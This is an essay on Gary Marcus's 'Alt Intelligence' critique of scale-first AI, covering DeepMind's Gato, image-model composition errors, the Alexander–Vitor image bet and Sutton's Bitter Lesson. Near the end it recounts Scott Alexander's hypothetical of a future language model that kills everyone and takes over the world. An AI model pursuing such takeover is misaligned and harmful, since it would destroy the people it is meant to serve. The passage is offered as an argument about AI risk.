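# Gary Marcus's "Alt Intelligence" and the Argument Against Scale-First AI

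## What Marcus meant by "Alt Intelligence"

"Alt Intelligence" is a name for attempts to build artificial intelligence from massive amounts of data, often data about what people do, instead of from an understanding of how intelligence works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus introduced the phrase in May 2022 in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the opening essay of a newsletter. Marcus was attacking the belief, then strong in the large AI laboratories, that existing methods would reach human-level AI if engineers made the models bigger and trained them on more data. He had argued against it for years, including in *Rebooting AI*, a book he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. A Twitter thread about a new AI system prompted the essay.

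### Gato and the tweet

On 12 May 2022 DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack real blocks with a robot arm. It used the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every task.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) explains how one network can do such different jobs. Gato represents all its inputs and outputs as tokens, small units that a network can read in sequence. Text becomes word fragments, an image becomes a series of patches, and a button press or the angle of a robot's joint becomes a whole number. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, then learns to predict what comes next in the sequence. When the predicted tokens stand for an action, Gato carries it out, adds what it observes to the sequence,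 and predicts again. Most of the training examples for games and robots came from other AI agents that could each already do one task well, and Gato learned to imitate them.

Gato was trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 involved controlling something and eight were datasets of images and text. Reed and colleagues scored the control tasks on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the specialist's result. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, showing middling skill across a wide range of tasks. In conversation, its replies were often superficial or false, which the team expected more scaling to improve.

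Scaling means making a model larger and training it with more data and computation. It is attractive because scores on many tests rise fairly predictably as these grow, so a laboratory can make progress by spending more, without waiting for a new idea. Gato was a small model, with about 1.2 billion parameters (weights) against 175 billion for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. According to The Decoder's report *Deepmind*, the team kept it small mainly because a larger network would have responded too slowly to control the robot arm. But the team also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters, and average performance rose with size. From this, Reed and colleagues hypothesized that scaling data, computation and parameters could produce an agent able to do many tasks and learn more with little extra training.

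An unimpressed columnist at The Next Web, in *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), compared Gato to a games console with 600 games on it and described it as "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". This is wrong about how Gato worked, because it was a single model. The underlying worry was more reasonable, and Jacob Andreas of MIT put it better in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, saying that doing many things at once is far from adapting to new tasks unlike those in the training.

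Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of the paper's co-authors, answered the column on 14 May in a thread that The Next Web reprinted. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He said the remaining work was to make models "bigger, safer, compute efficient, faster at sampling, smarter memory", with more kinds of input and innovative data. Solving these "scaling challenges", he said, would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Marcus defines as AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. De Freitas added that research on memory was needed but "philosophy about symbols" was not, because big networks had no trouble creating and manipulating symbols.

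### The definition and its loose ends

Marcus saw the thread when he woke and wrote his reply the same day. The reply opens with the founders of AI, defines Alt Intelligence, and lists errors made by that spring's image and language systems under the heading "A Dose of Reality". Marcus then responds to the thread almost line by line, including its approving mention of Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, and ends with a plea to learn from how people reason and acquire language.

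Marcus defines Alt Intelligence as the use of massive data "as a substitute for intelligence", rather than the building of machines that solve problems in ways related to human intelligence. He thanks Naveen Rao, an entrepreneur in AI chips and software, for the term.

A system can fit one half of the definition much better than the other. One of the essay's own examples of success in this style is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions, and chess masters helped tune how it judged them. It fits the first half of the definition because it did not play like a person, but it hardly fits the second because its strength did not come from massive data. Gato fits both, though for much of its training it copied the behaviour of other machines. The essay is easiest to follow if the first half is treated as the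 main test, so that a system belongs to Alt Intelligence when its makers did not set out to learn from minds.

Readers of the essay tend to confuse three terms. Alt Intelligence is a broad family of approaches. Scaling is one method within that family, and was its "predominant strand" in 2022. Scaling-Uber-Alles is the claim that scaling will lead to AGI without fundamentally new ideas. Marcus writes that there is "nothing wrong, per se" with pursuing Alt Intelligence, since nobody yet knew how to build a system with human flexibility and people ought to try different routes. He grants that scaling has had some great successes, but he objects to Scaling-Uber-Alles and to what he calls the hubris of researchers who ruled out other routes.

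Marcus's verdict on Gato near the end of the essay blurs this a little. He writes that Gato does not work like the brain or learn like a child, and also that it does not understand language and cannot be trusted with critical tasks. A believer in scaling can accept that Gato is nothing like a child, because the bet is that it need not be. The complaints about understanding and trust could count against scaling, but only if more scale would not fix those problems.

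### How far de Freitas really went

Marcus concedes that the name Scaling-Uber-Alles is "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. In his thread, de Freitas calls for efficiency, better memory and new kinds of data, and names S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, as a research direction. Marcus objects that nothing on this list, except perhaps "smarter memory", draws on cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy. The two therefore disagreed more about where to look for solutions than about whether more research was needed.

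This makes the claim hard to test. If a new kind of memory counts as scaling, almost any engineering advance can be counted as support for de Freitas. Otherwise, he never held the pure view that the name suggests.

Marcus's later summaries leave out some of the concession. In a newsletter post from later in 2022, he described the hypothesis as AGI arising from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation", which is still close to the thread. In a 2025 Fortune column, he described it as reaching AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that train these models), which is easier to refute than the position de Freitas posted. Marcus also quotes the tweet in the column, but cuts it off with "[etc]" after "compute efficient", just before the words about faster sampling, smarter memory and innovative data.

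### The founders and the hybrid alternative

Marcus contrasts the mood of 2022 with the work of three of the people who began the field. John McCarthy wrote on why machines need common sense. Marvin Minsky searched the human mind for clues to a better AI. Herbert Simon hoped to write theories of mental processes as computer programs that would simulate what each theory predicted a person would do. Simon wanted to explain human thought, whereas McCarthy mostly wanted to set down common sense in formal logic, whether or not brains work that way. But all three believed that somebody has to work out what thinking involves before a machine can do it, and Marcus misses that conviction in their successors. He does not want AI to copy the human mind, which he describes as saddled with poor memory and bias.

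The alternative he prefers is now usually called neurosymbolic AI. Symbol manipulation is computing with explicit symbols and rules, as in algebra, where the rule that doubles *x* works for any number, including numbers nobody has tried before. Neural networks learn from examples and are good at handling messy material such as photographs and speech, but a rule learned this way may hold only for inputs similar to those examples. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. For instance, a network might recognise the objects in a picture and pass them to a program that reasons about their positions. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) had laid out a plan of this type with four ingredients: a hybrid architecture, large stores of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and cognitive models. A cognitive model here is an internal record of what exists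 in a situation and how it changes, like the one a reader keeps while following a story.

De Freitas's line about symbols was a reply to this whole programme, whether or not he had Marcus in mind. Nobody in the exchange denied that intelligence uses symbols. De Freitas thought large networks would learn to handle them on their own, while Marcus thought designers would have to build in the machinery, and pointed out that the networks of 2022 still made mistakes with phrases as simple as "red cube on blue cube". Marcus argues for both hybrid design and inspiration from the mind, but the two are separate. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves, yet Marcus counts it among the systems that owed little to human intelligence.

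### First reception, and what became of the words

The news coverage claimed more than DeepMind's own researchers would defend. The headline of Cuthbertson's (2022) article in The Independent, *'The Game is Over'*, described DeepMind as on the verge of human-level AI, but the source was one researcher's tweet. When MIT Technology Review asked two other co-authors of the Gato paper whether the system was heading towards AGI, neither would say. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to forecasting the stock market, and Scott Reed called the question very hard.

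Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, went further in public. The Decoder reported that he wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," but saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would reach human-level generalisation, and was glad that DeepMind was working in several directions. Marcus quotes him with relief at the end of the essay. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument within days. In The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he credits models like Gato with some progress but says that basic concepts are still missing. Doubt about Scaling-Uber-Alles was therefore respectable inside the industry from the start, which is somewhat at odds with the essay's description of a field that had stopped listening.

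Other critics reached the same conclusion independently of Marcus. In *Scaling False Peaks*, Henney (2022) likened Gato to a false summit and argued that large systems usually need different organising principles from small ones, just as a company does not grow to the size of Amazon by using bigger spreadsheets. The analogy is a fair warning but does not prove the point. Henney also took Gato's small size as a hint that progress lies in doing more with less. This argument is weaker, because the team had kept Gato small to suit the robot arm and got better results from each larger version.

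De Freitas, by Marcus's account later that year, never replied.

The Next Web and The Decoder both repeated "Alt Intelligence" in their reports on the quarrel, always as Marcus's phrase, but it does not seem to have spread much further. Henney doesn't use it, and neither does Marcus's own magazine version of the argument, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, which attacks the same tweet and the same model. Before the end of 2022, Marcus wrote that people now generally called de Freitas's hypothesis "scaling maximalism", but he was an interested party, and later writers have not settled on that phrase. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses "the scaling hypothesis" and "Scale-Maxed". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agentic systems as the path to AGI, places the Gato paper under the view that "monolithic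 scaling is enough". In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind simply ask whether scaling is enough, though about the step from AGI to superintelligence.

These names all refer to the claim about scale or the strategy behind it. None of them replaces "Alt Intelligence" as a name for the wider family, though Marcus has also blurred the distinction. Looking back in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (December 2025), he uses the old definition of Alt Intelligence, massive data as a substitute for intelligence, to describe the idea behind scaling.

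## Errors as evidence that scale is not enough

Marcus's main evidence against Scaling-Uber-Alles is a collection of mistakes. His argument from them has three steps:

1. Large models make errors that nobody who understood the task would make.
2. Errors of this kind have persisted since 1988, although models and training sets have grown enormously.
3. So something other than scale is probably missing.

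The date refers to two articles, one by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and one by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Since then, Marcus writes, training data had grown from megabytes to gigabytes and parameter counts from millions to trillions, yet the failures remained. He offers this as evidence, not proof, saying that the errors "might" signal the need for a fundamental rethink. He is right to be cautious, because observing an error at one point in time doesn't show whether scale is slowly removing it or can never remove it.

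Many of Marcus's examples are failures of compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and their arrangement. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" contain the same words. To draw either one, a system has to attach each colour to the right cube, which researchers call binding, and put the right cube on top.

### Red cube, blue cube

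DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI announced in April 2022, could produce a photorealistic image of an astronaut riding a horse, but it struggled with the two cubes. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's own paper on the system, reports this problem and suggests a cause.

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a network that turns a picture or a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the content. One part of DALL-E 2 uses the caption to predict the CLIP embedding of a suitable picture, and another part draws a picture from that embedding. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the embedding does not explicitly record which colour belongs to which object. When they redrew pictures from their CLIP embeddings alone, the copies often mixed up objects and their attributes. GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model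 that works from the caption without this intermediate step, did better on the cubes.

Marcus mentions in passing that DALL-E 2's predecessor did better, but this weakens his example. If an older neural network could handle the prompt better, the failure is stronger evidence about one design choice in DALL-E 2 than about neural networks in general. It doesn't help the case for scale much either, since a larger copy of the same design might have lost the same information. Later work on another image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, supports this reading. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) raised that model's score for matching colours to objects from 0.38 to 0.54 by improving the text embeddings. Something other than scale was missing, as Marcus argued, but the fix was fairly modest engineering.

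*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reports other errors besides the cubes. Marcus and his colleagues tried fourteen captions that they expected to be hard, with ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. DALL-E 2 drew a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a similar blue one correctly once in ten tries. It never correctly drew an old man talking to his parents, because it did not make the parents older than the man. When the caption asked for a couple in a downpour with no umbrellas, half of the oil paintings included an umbrella. Marcus and his colleagues add that the right measure depends on the use, since an artist can pick the best of ten images, but a safety-critical system has to be right nearly every time.

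Other researchers found related faults. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 broke basic rules about how words refer to things, and leaves open whether scale or design was the cause.

### Alexander's retests

In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander disputed the second step of the argument. He agreed that each new model made silly mistakes, but thought the next model usually fixed them. To test this, he gave Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3.

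Nine of the prompts were ones that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had failed. The newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. For instance, when a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 had given the total as 24, while the newer model answered four. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's published examples. He then tested the newer model on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it 4.5 out of six. It got half a mark on a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, because it still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court but added that this was not normal attire.

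Alexander extrapolated from this to images. He expected that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve the problems with DALL-E 2.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given prompt had gone up. But he replied that the important question was whether the general weakness had gone, and fixing particular prompts could not show that. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the published examples might have been in it. Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the newer one failed prompts that the older one had passed. When Davis ran all the prompts from his and Marcus's GPT-3 article, the improvement was much more modest, and some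 results had got worse.

Davis's objection is strong. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so retesting only its failures will tend to show progress even if the model has not changed. Still, cookies and dry cleaning are ordinary subjects, and five to seven out of nine is a large change to attribute to luck. Marcus did not dispute the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he argued that it was not progress in understanding, because the models still lacked an internal picture of how the world works.

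Alexander answered in a second post, this time attacking the first step. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Marcus had written that he would take his own children to a neurologist if they routinely made errors like GPT-3's. Alexander argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some component that adults have, and that she does the same kind of thinking less well.

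One child and a short list of questions cannot settle much, and it is impossible to tell from a total score whether the child's mistakes resembled the model's. But the comparison weakens the idea that a silly error proves a lack of understanding, since understanding comes in degrees. Alexander also noted that GPT-3, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, reasoned noticeably better, so he saw no reason to be sure that improvement would stop short of human level. He put the odds that scaled-up pattern matching would reach human level at close to 50-50.

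Marcus had offered a bet of his own that, if given access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. They disagreed about what those failures would mean, so lists of failures changed neither man's mind.

### The image bet

Alexander's actual bet was with a commenter called Vitor, for $100. Marcus was not a party to it. Vitor believed that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed on five prompts:

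- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, with a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital art picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

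On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get ten attempts at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Robots could replace people in the images because some models refused to draw people. The scores below come from Alexander's history of the bet.

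| Date | Model | Score | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | none | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1/5 | cat | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | cat, farmer | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3/5 | cat, farmer, llama | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | all | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won after three months, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on the best llama, whose bell looked more like a globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody who saw the fox mentioned lipstick.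 Alexander withdrew the claim.

In December 2024, Alexander judged three of the five scenes correct, which was enough to win the bet, but he could not reach Surge AI for a second opinion and let the bet continue. He writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o then produced all five scenes on the first try. Gwern agreed, although the basketball looked red only after allowing for the picture's overall yellow tint.

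### What the win showed

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that a company can always patch a known failure. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits built into large language models.

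Contamination can't explain everything. By Marcus's own account, GPT-4o also succeeded with a prompt that was not part of the bet, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. The stage scene is also much harder than anything in the bet, because each of its five figures breaks a strong expectation about bodies or bicycles.

Vitor's prediction that fixing this weakness would take something close to human-level AI did badly, as scores went from 0/5 to 5/5 in three years. Alexander was therefore right that an embarrassing failure is a poor guide to what the next few systems will be unable to do. But he was wrong to talk of mastery, because the rule required only one good image in ten, which is the artist's standard, and DALL-E 2 had already met it on five of the fourteen captions in 2022. Alexander also admits that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt of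 his, about a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared this to a person trying to hold too many instructions in mind at once, and guessed that a system that plans, draws one part at a time and checks its work would fix the problem.

The bet also did not test scale by itself. Alexander had forecast a bigger DALL-E of basically the same design, but the winning model had a different design. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole picture step by step. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the winning image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI had also built it into GPT-4o, so that it could use everything the language model had learned.

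Gabriel Goh, who led the research, speculated that the sequential method might explain the improved binding, Kylie Robison reported for The Verge (*OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*). Goh told her that most image models began to mix up colours and shapes at five to eight objects, while this one could manage 15 to 20. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 20. It attributes the model's abilities to joint training on images and text followed by "aggressive post-training", and does not give a parameter count.

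The two designs may differ less than OpenAI's description suggests. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, and the classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-made. GPT-4o may therefore use diffusion for the last stage of drawing, though it would still be very different from DALL-E 2.

So the bet cannot show that size alone fixed the errors. It also doesn't support Marcus's preferred remedy, because nothing OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o's image generator involves built-in symbols or a lesson from cognitive science. The result comes closest to what de Freitas had asked for in his thread, which was more kinds of input and better data as well as bigger models.

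### Image models in late 2026

Either side of the argument can now find single prompts that support its view. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture, made with ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking the same model for a spider missing its left front leg and getting one missing a different leg. Another user later got the requested spider after a few attempts.

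Benchmarks are a better guide because they test many prompts against one standard. GenEval, introduced in 2023, covers prompts similar to the red cube one, with a few objects and their colours, numbers and positions. The top score has risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, though its prompts are now as public as Alexander's were. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists results for the composition part of a harder test, T2I-CoReBench. GPT-Image-1, the model behind GPT-4o's pictures, and Google's Nano Banana each score about 80 out of 100. Both score lowest, about 73, on prompts that describe several relations between objects.

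*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the hardest recent test. It has 801 prompts for images, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Software grades an image by marking the relevant objects and then counting or measuring them, and its verdicts matched those of human judges 95% of the time. The strict score is the percentage of graded images that meet every requirement.

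Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the image models, with 23.9. OpenAI's models improved with each release, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0, 10.2 and then 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that are difficult for the best models, so these scores don't show how often the models fail on everyday requests. Some of the prompts also test chemistry or general knowledge more than composition. Even so, Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 still seems likely to hold. The failures have also become harder to interpret, because many people would make mistakes with the 23 dice, while anyone who understands the compass prompt could sketch it correctly.

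Some of the remaining errors come from failing to work out what to draw. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that require a calculation, like the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, which fits Alexander's guess about planning. But on spatial and 3D prompts the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so a better description did not help the model arrange things correctly.

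GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing a program for a web page, got the highest score, 40.5, but scored only 26.7 on the spatial and 3D prompts. Its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models, but a program can specify exactly how many dice there are and where each one goes. De Freitas could point out that a large network had learned to handle symbols by itself, and Marcus could point out that it did best when it worked through explicit symbols.

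## The bitter lesson and learning from the human mind

De Freitas closed his thread with an approving reference to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on the history of AI, and Marcus devotes a good part of his reply to the essay. Sutton looks back over 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem "by a large margin". Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from the rewards it gets.

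His explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a chess program mainly by adding more knowledge of chess. But as computing power gets cheaper, a simpler program that can use more of it soon overtakes one built on chess knowledge. Sutton accepts that human knowledge always helps at first, but argues that progress later levels off and the hand-built parts get in the way of methods that could use more computation.

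Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, when programs combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to judge who is winning. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with very little built in replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges or cylinders.

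He concludes that researchers should favour search and learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. Because the world is endlessly complicated, he also thinks researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the ability to discover such things.

### Computation or data

Marcus summarises Sutton's essay as saying that AI has advanced only through "more data, computed over more effectively". But Sutton mentions data only once, when he refers to the "huge training sets" used in speech recognition. Self-play needs no human data because the program generates its own games. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) suggested that the contrast was with scaling data, Sutton changed the phrase to "scaling with human input".

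The difference matters because massive data, often about human behaviour, defines Alt Intelligence. A language model that learns from the internet uses an enormous amount of computation, but it also absorbs a great deal of human knowledge. By Sutton's argument, the computation should help, but the human knowledge is likely to cause trouble.

Many of the essay's admirers missed this too. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, from a hard reading, that scale is all you need. Sutton invites the hard reading when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". But people still have to invent the methods that use computation, and in 2026 he said outright that AI needs "fancy algorithms",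 provided they scale.

### "Only half right"

Marcus thinks Sutton is almost correct about the past but has no good grounds for his prediction about the future. He concedes that, when he wrote, big data had outperformed knowledge engineering, in which people write what they know into a program as explicit rules, in most domains. He then raises three objections.

The first is that nearly all the world's software, from web browsers to spreadsheets, still depends on knowledge engineering. Sutton, however, was writing about AI research, and web browsers aren't meant to be intelligent. Marcus's own example is harder to dismiss because it learns. Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature created by Sumit Gulwani, can learn a pattern from a single example. If a user types "Ada" beside "Lovelace, Ada", it fills in the first names for the rest of the column. It searches for a short program that fits the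 example, written in a small language that its designers made for editing text. Search is one of the two methods Sutton favours, but here the designers used their own knowledge to define which programs could be searched.

Language models now write much of the world's new software, so the objection no longer shows that people have to do the knowledge engineering. Marcus doubted that any pure deep learning system could match Flash Fill. That doubt now looks mistaken, because a language model can write the necessary program itself, although Flash Fill does the job without a giant network. But the models write ordinary code, with explicit variables and rules, so Marcus can fairly say that the world's software still runs on symbols.

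Marcus next objects that AI had solved virtually none of the critical problems that cognitive scientists such as Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and Jerry Fodor had been pointing out for decades. He says the field was not close to having a system that could read any text well enough to build a model of what the speaker means and intends, or one that could reason about any problem and give a coherent answer.

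The second of these has held up poorly. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) could already point to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications, and the mathematical results of 2026 went much further. In a 2022 letter supporting Marcus, Pinker argued that GPT-3 was not set up to deal with intentions and that this was why "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email", but people now use its successors to do so.

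It is harder to settle whether such systems build a model of what a speaker means, because the answer depends partly on what counts as a model. Patel complains that critics define a world model by the process they think is needed to build one, rather than by what a system with one could do. The complaint is reasonable, but a system can also produce a good answer through something shallower than understanding, and Marcus was asking about understanding.

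His last objection is that success on a few problems does not guarantee success on all of them, and he calls the assumption that it does "sheer inductive folly." But Sutton also explains why the pattern should continue: computation gets cheaper, while human knowledge of a problem does not grow at the same rate. The weak point of Sutton's argument is his choice of examples. A program can generate as many games of chess or Go as it needs, and the rules determine who won. But as ICLR Blogposts points out, somebody has to write a text before a model can learn from it, and the quality varies with the writer's motives.

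Sutton has since moved partly towards Marcus's position on this. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He was answering a question about the world after AGI, so he was not withdrawing the advice for today. The objection that a past pattern need not continue also applies to Marcus, who treats the persistence of errors since 1988 as a sign that they will continue.

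### How Deep Blue and AlphaGo were built

Marcus cites Deep Blue and AlphaGo as examples of success without human intelligence. He says Deep Blue "owed nothing" to it and AlphaGo "owed little", but neither description fits how the machine was built.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using more than 8,000 features, some of which came from chess books. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 to test and develop its chess knowledge. The machine also favoured opening moves that grandmasters had often played, and could sometimes play one without searching. Sutton leaves this out as well when he describes the winner as a "simpler, search-based approach".

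AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) explains that its neural networks learned from professional human games and from self-play. AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned without human games and beat the earlier version, which is good evidence for Sutton's argument. Its designers still supplied the rules of Go and the method of searching through moves, neither of which it could have learned for itself.

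In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate, and that AI needed to pay more attention to innate machinery. Oddly, four years later he said AlphaGo owed little to human intelligence. The two positions are consistent only if "human intelligence" means how people think, not what they know about Go or programming. On that reading, Deep Blue and AlphaGo relied on human knowledge, but their designers did not need a theory of the human mind.

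### What the Wright brothers borrowed

Marcus nevertheless concludes that anyone who wants to build AGI will have to "learn something from humans" about how they reason, understand the physical world, and acquire language and complex concepts. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned from how birds control their flight without copying them. He writes that knowing what to borrow is probably more than half the challenge.

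The aeroplane comparison shows that borrowing from nature can help, but Marcus concludes that AI cannot do without it. One successful invention can't establish that, and Marcus has just warned against generalising from a few successes. The comparison also serves the other side. Pinker uses it in his letter to argue that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently. Patel suggests that training on human text may be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds.

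A weaker claim, that AI research can benefit from studying natural minds, is easier to defend. Convolution, one of the few ideas that Sutton says modern vision systems still build in, came partly from research on the visual cortex of animals. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that he takes a lot of inspiration from how animals learn but doesn't treat it as a constraint. He and Marcus both look to natural minds, but Sutton wants to borrow the process of learning, while Marcus also wants to build in some of what a mind starts with. That is close to what Sutton advises researchers to leave out in "The Bitter Lesson."

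### A different kind of mind

Alexander, whose retests of GPT-3 started his exchange with Marcus, questioned whether the human mind had a special ingredient for AI to borrow. He suggested that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds layers of abstraction, some of which eventually work like formal logic. When one part of a brain is damaged, another can often take over, so he doubted that each ability needs its own structure. Brains also have a fairly consistent area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. He added that the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees gave evolution enough time to enlarge the brain but not to produce a fundamentally new design.

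These are reasons to take the idea seriously, and Alexander claims no more than that. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites interviews in which the Soviet psychologist Luria told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander takes this as a sign that people have to learn abstract logic from their culture. But the man added that he could believe an old man who had seen a white bear, which is sensible reasoning about evidence.

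Animals also start life with a good deal already in place. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla, discusses the Sutton interview in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and argues that no animal could learn this from scratch in that time, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. This supports Marcus on innateness, though it leaves open whether engineers have to design the starting point by hand.

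Alexander also argues that language models may be powerful and dangerous even if what they do is quite different from human thinking. He imagines a future GPT that kills everyone and takes over the world. Alien archaeologists later find accounts of Caesar and Alexander the Great in its training data and conclude that it was only matching patterns and had no true intelligence, which would make no difference to the people it killed. He adds that people have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do without general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry, but Deep Blue beat grandmasters and could not even play checkers.

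Marcus's essay gives no reason to dismiss this danger. He doubts that Gato can be trusted with critical tasks and warns that it "doesn't align with human values". A system with those faults can do harm without being anything like a person. Pinker drew a reassuring conclusion from similar doubts. He argued that intelligence always depends on a goal and an environment, so there would be no all-powerful superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". But Alexander's scenario only requires a machine that is better than people at enough of the things that matter.

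### Sutton turns on language models

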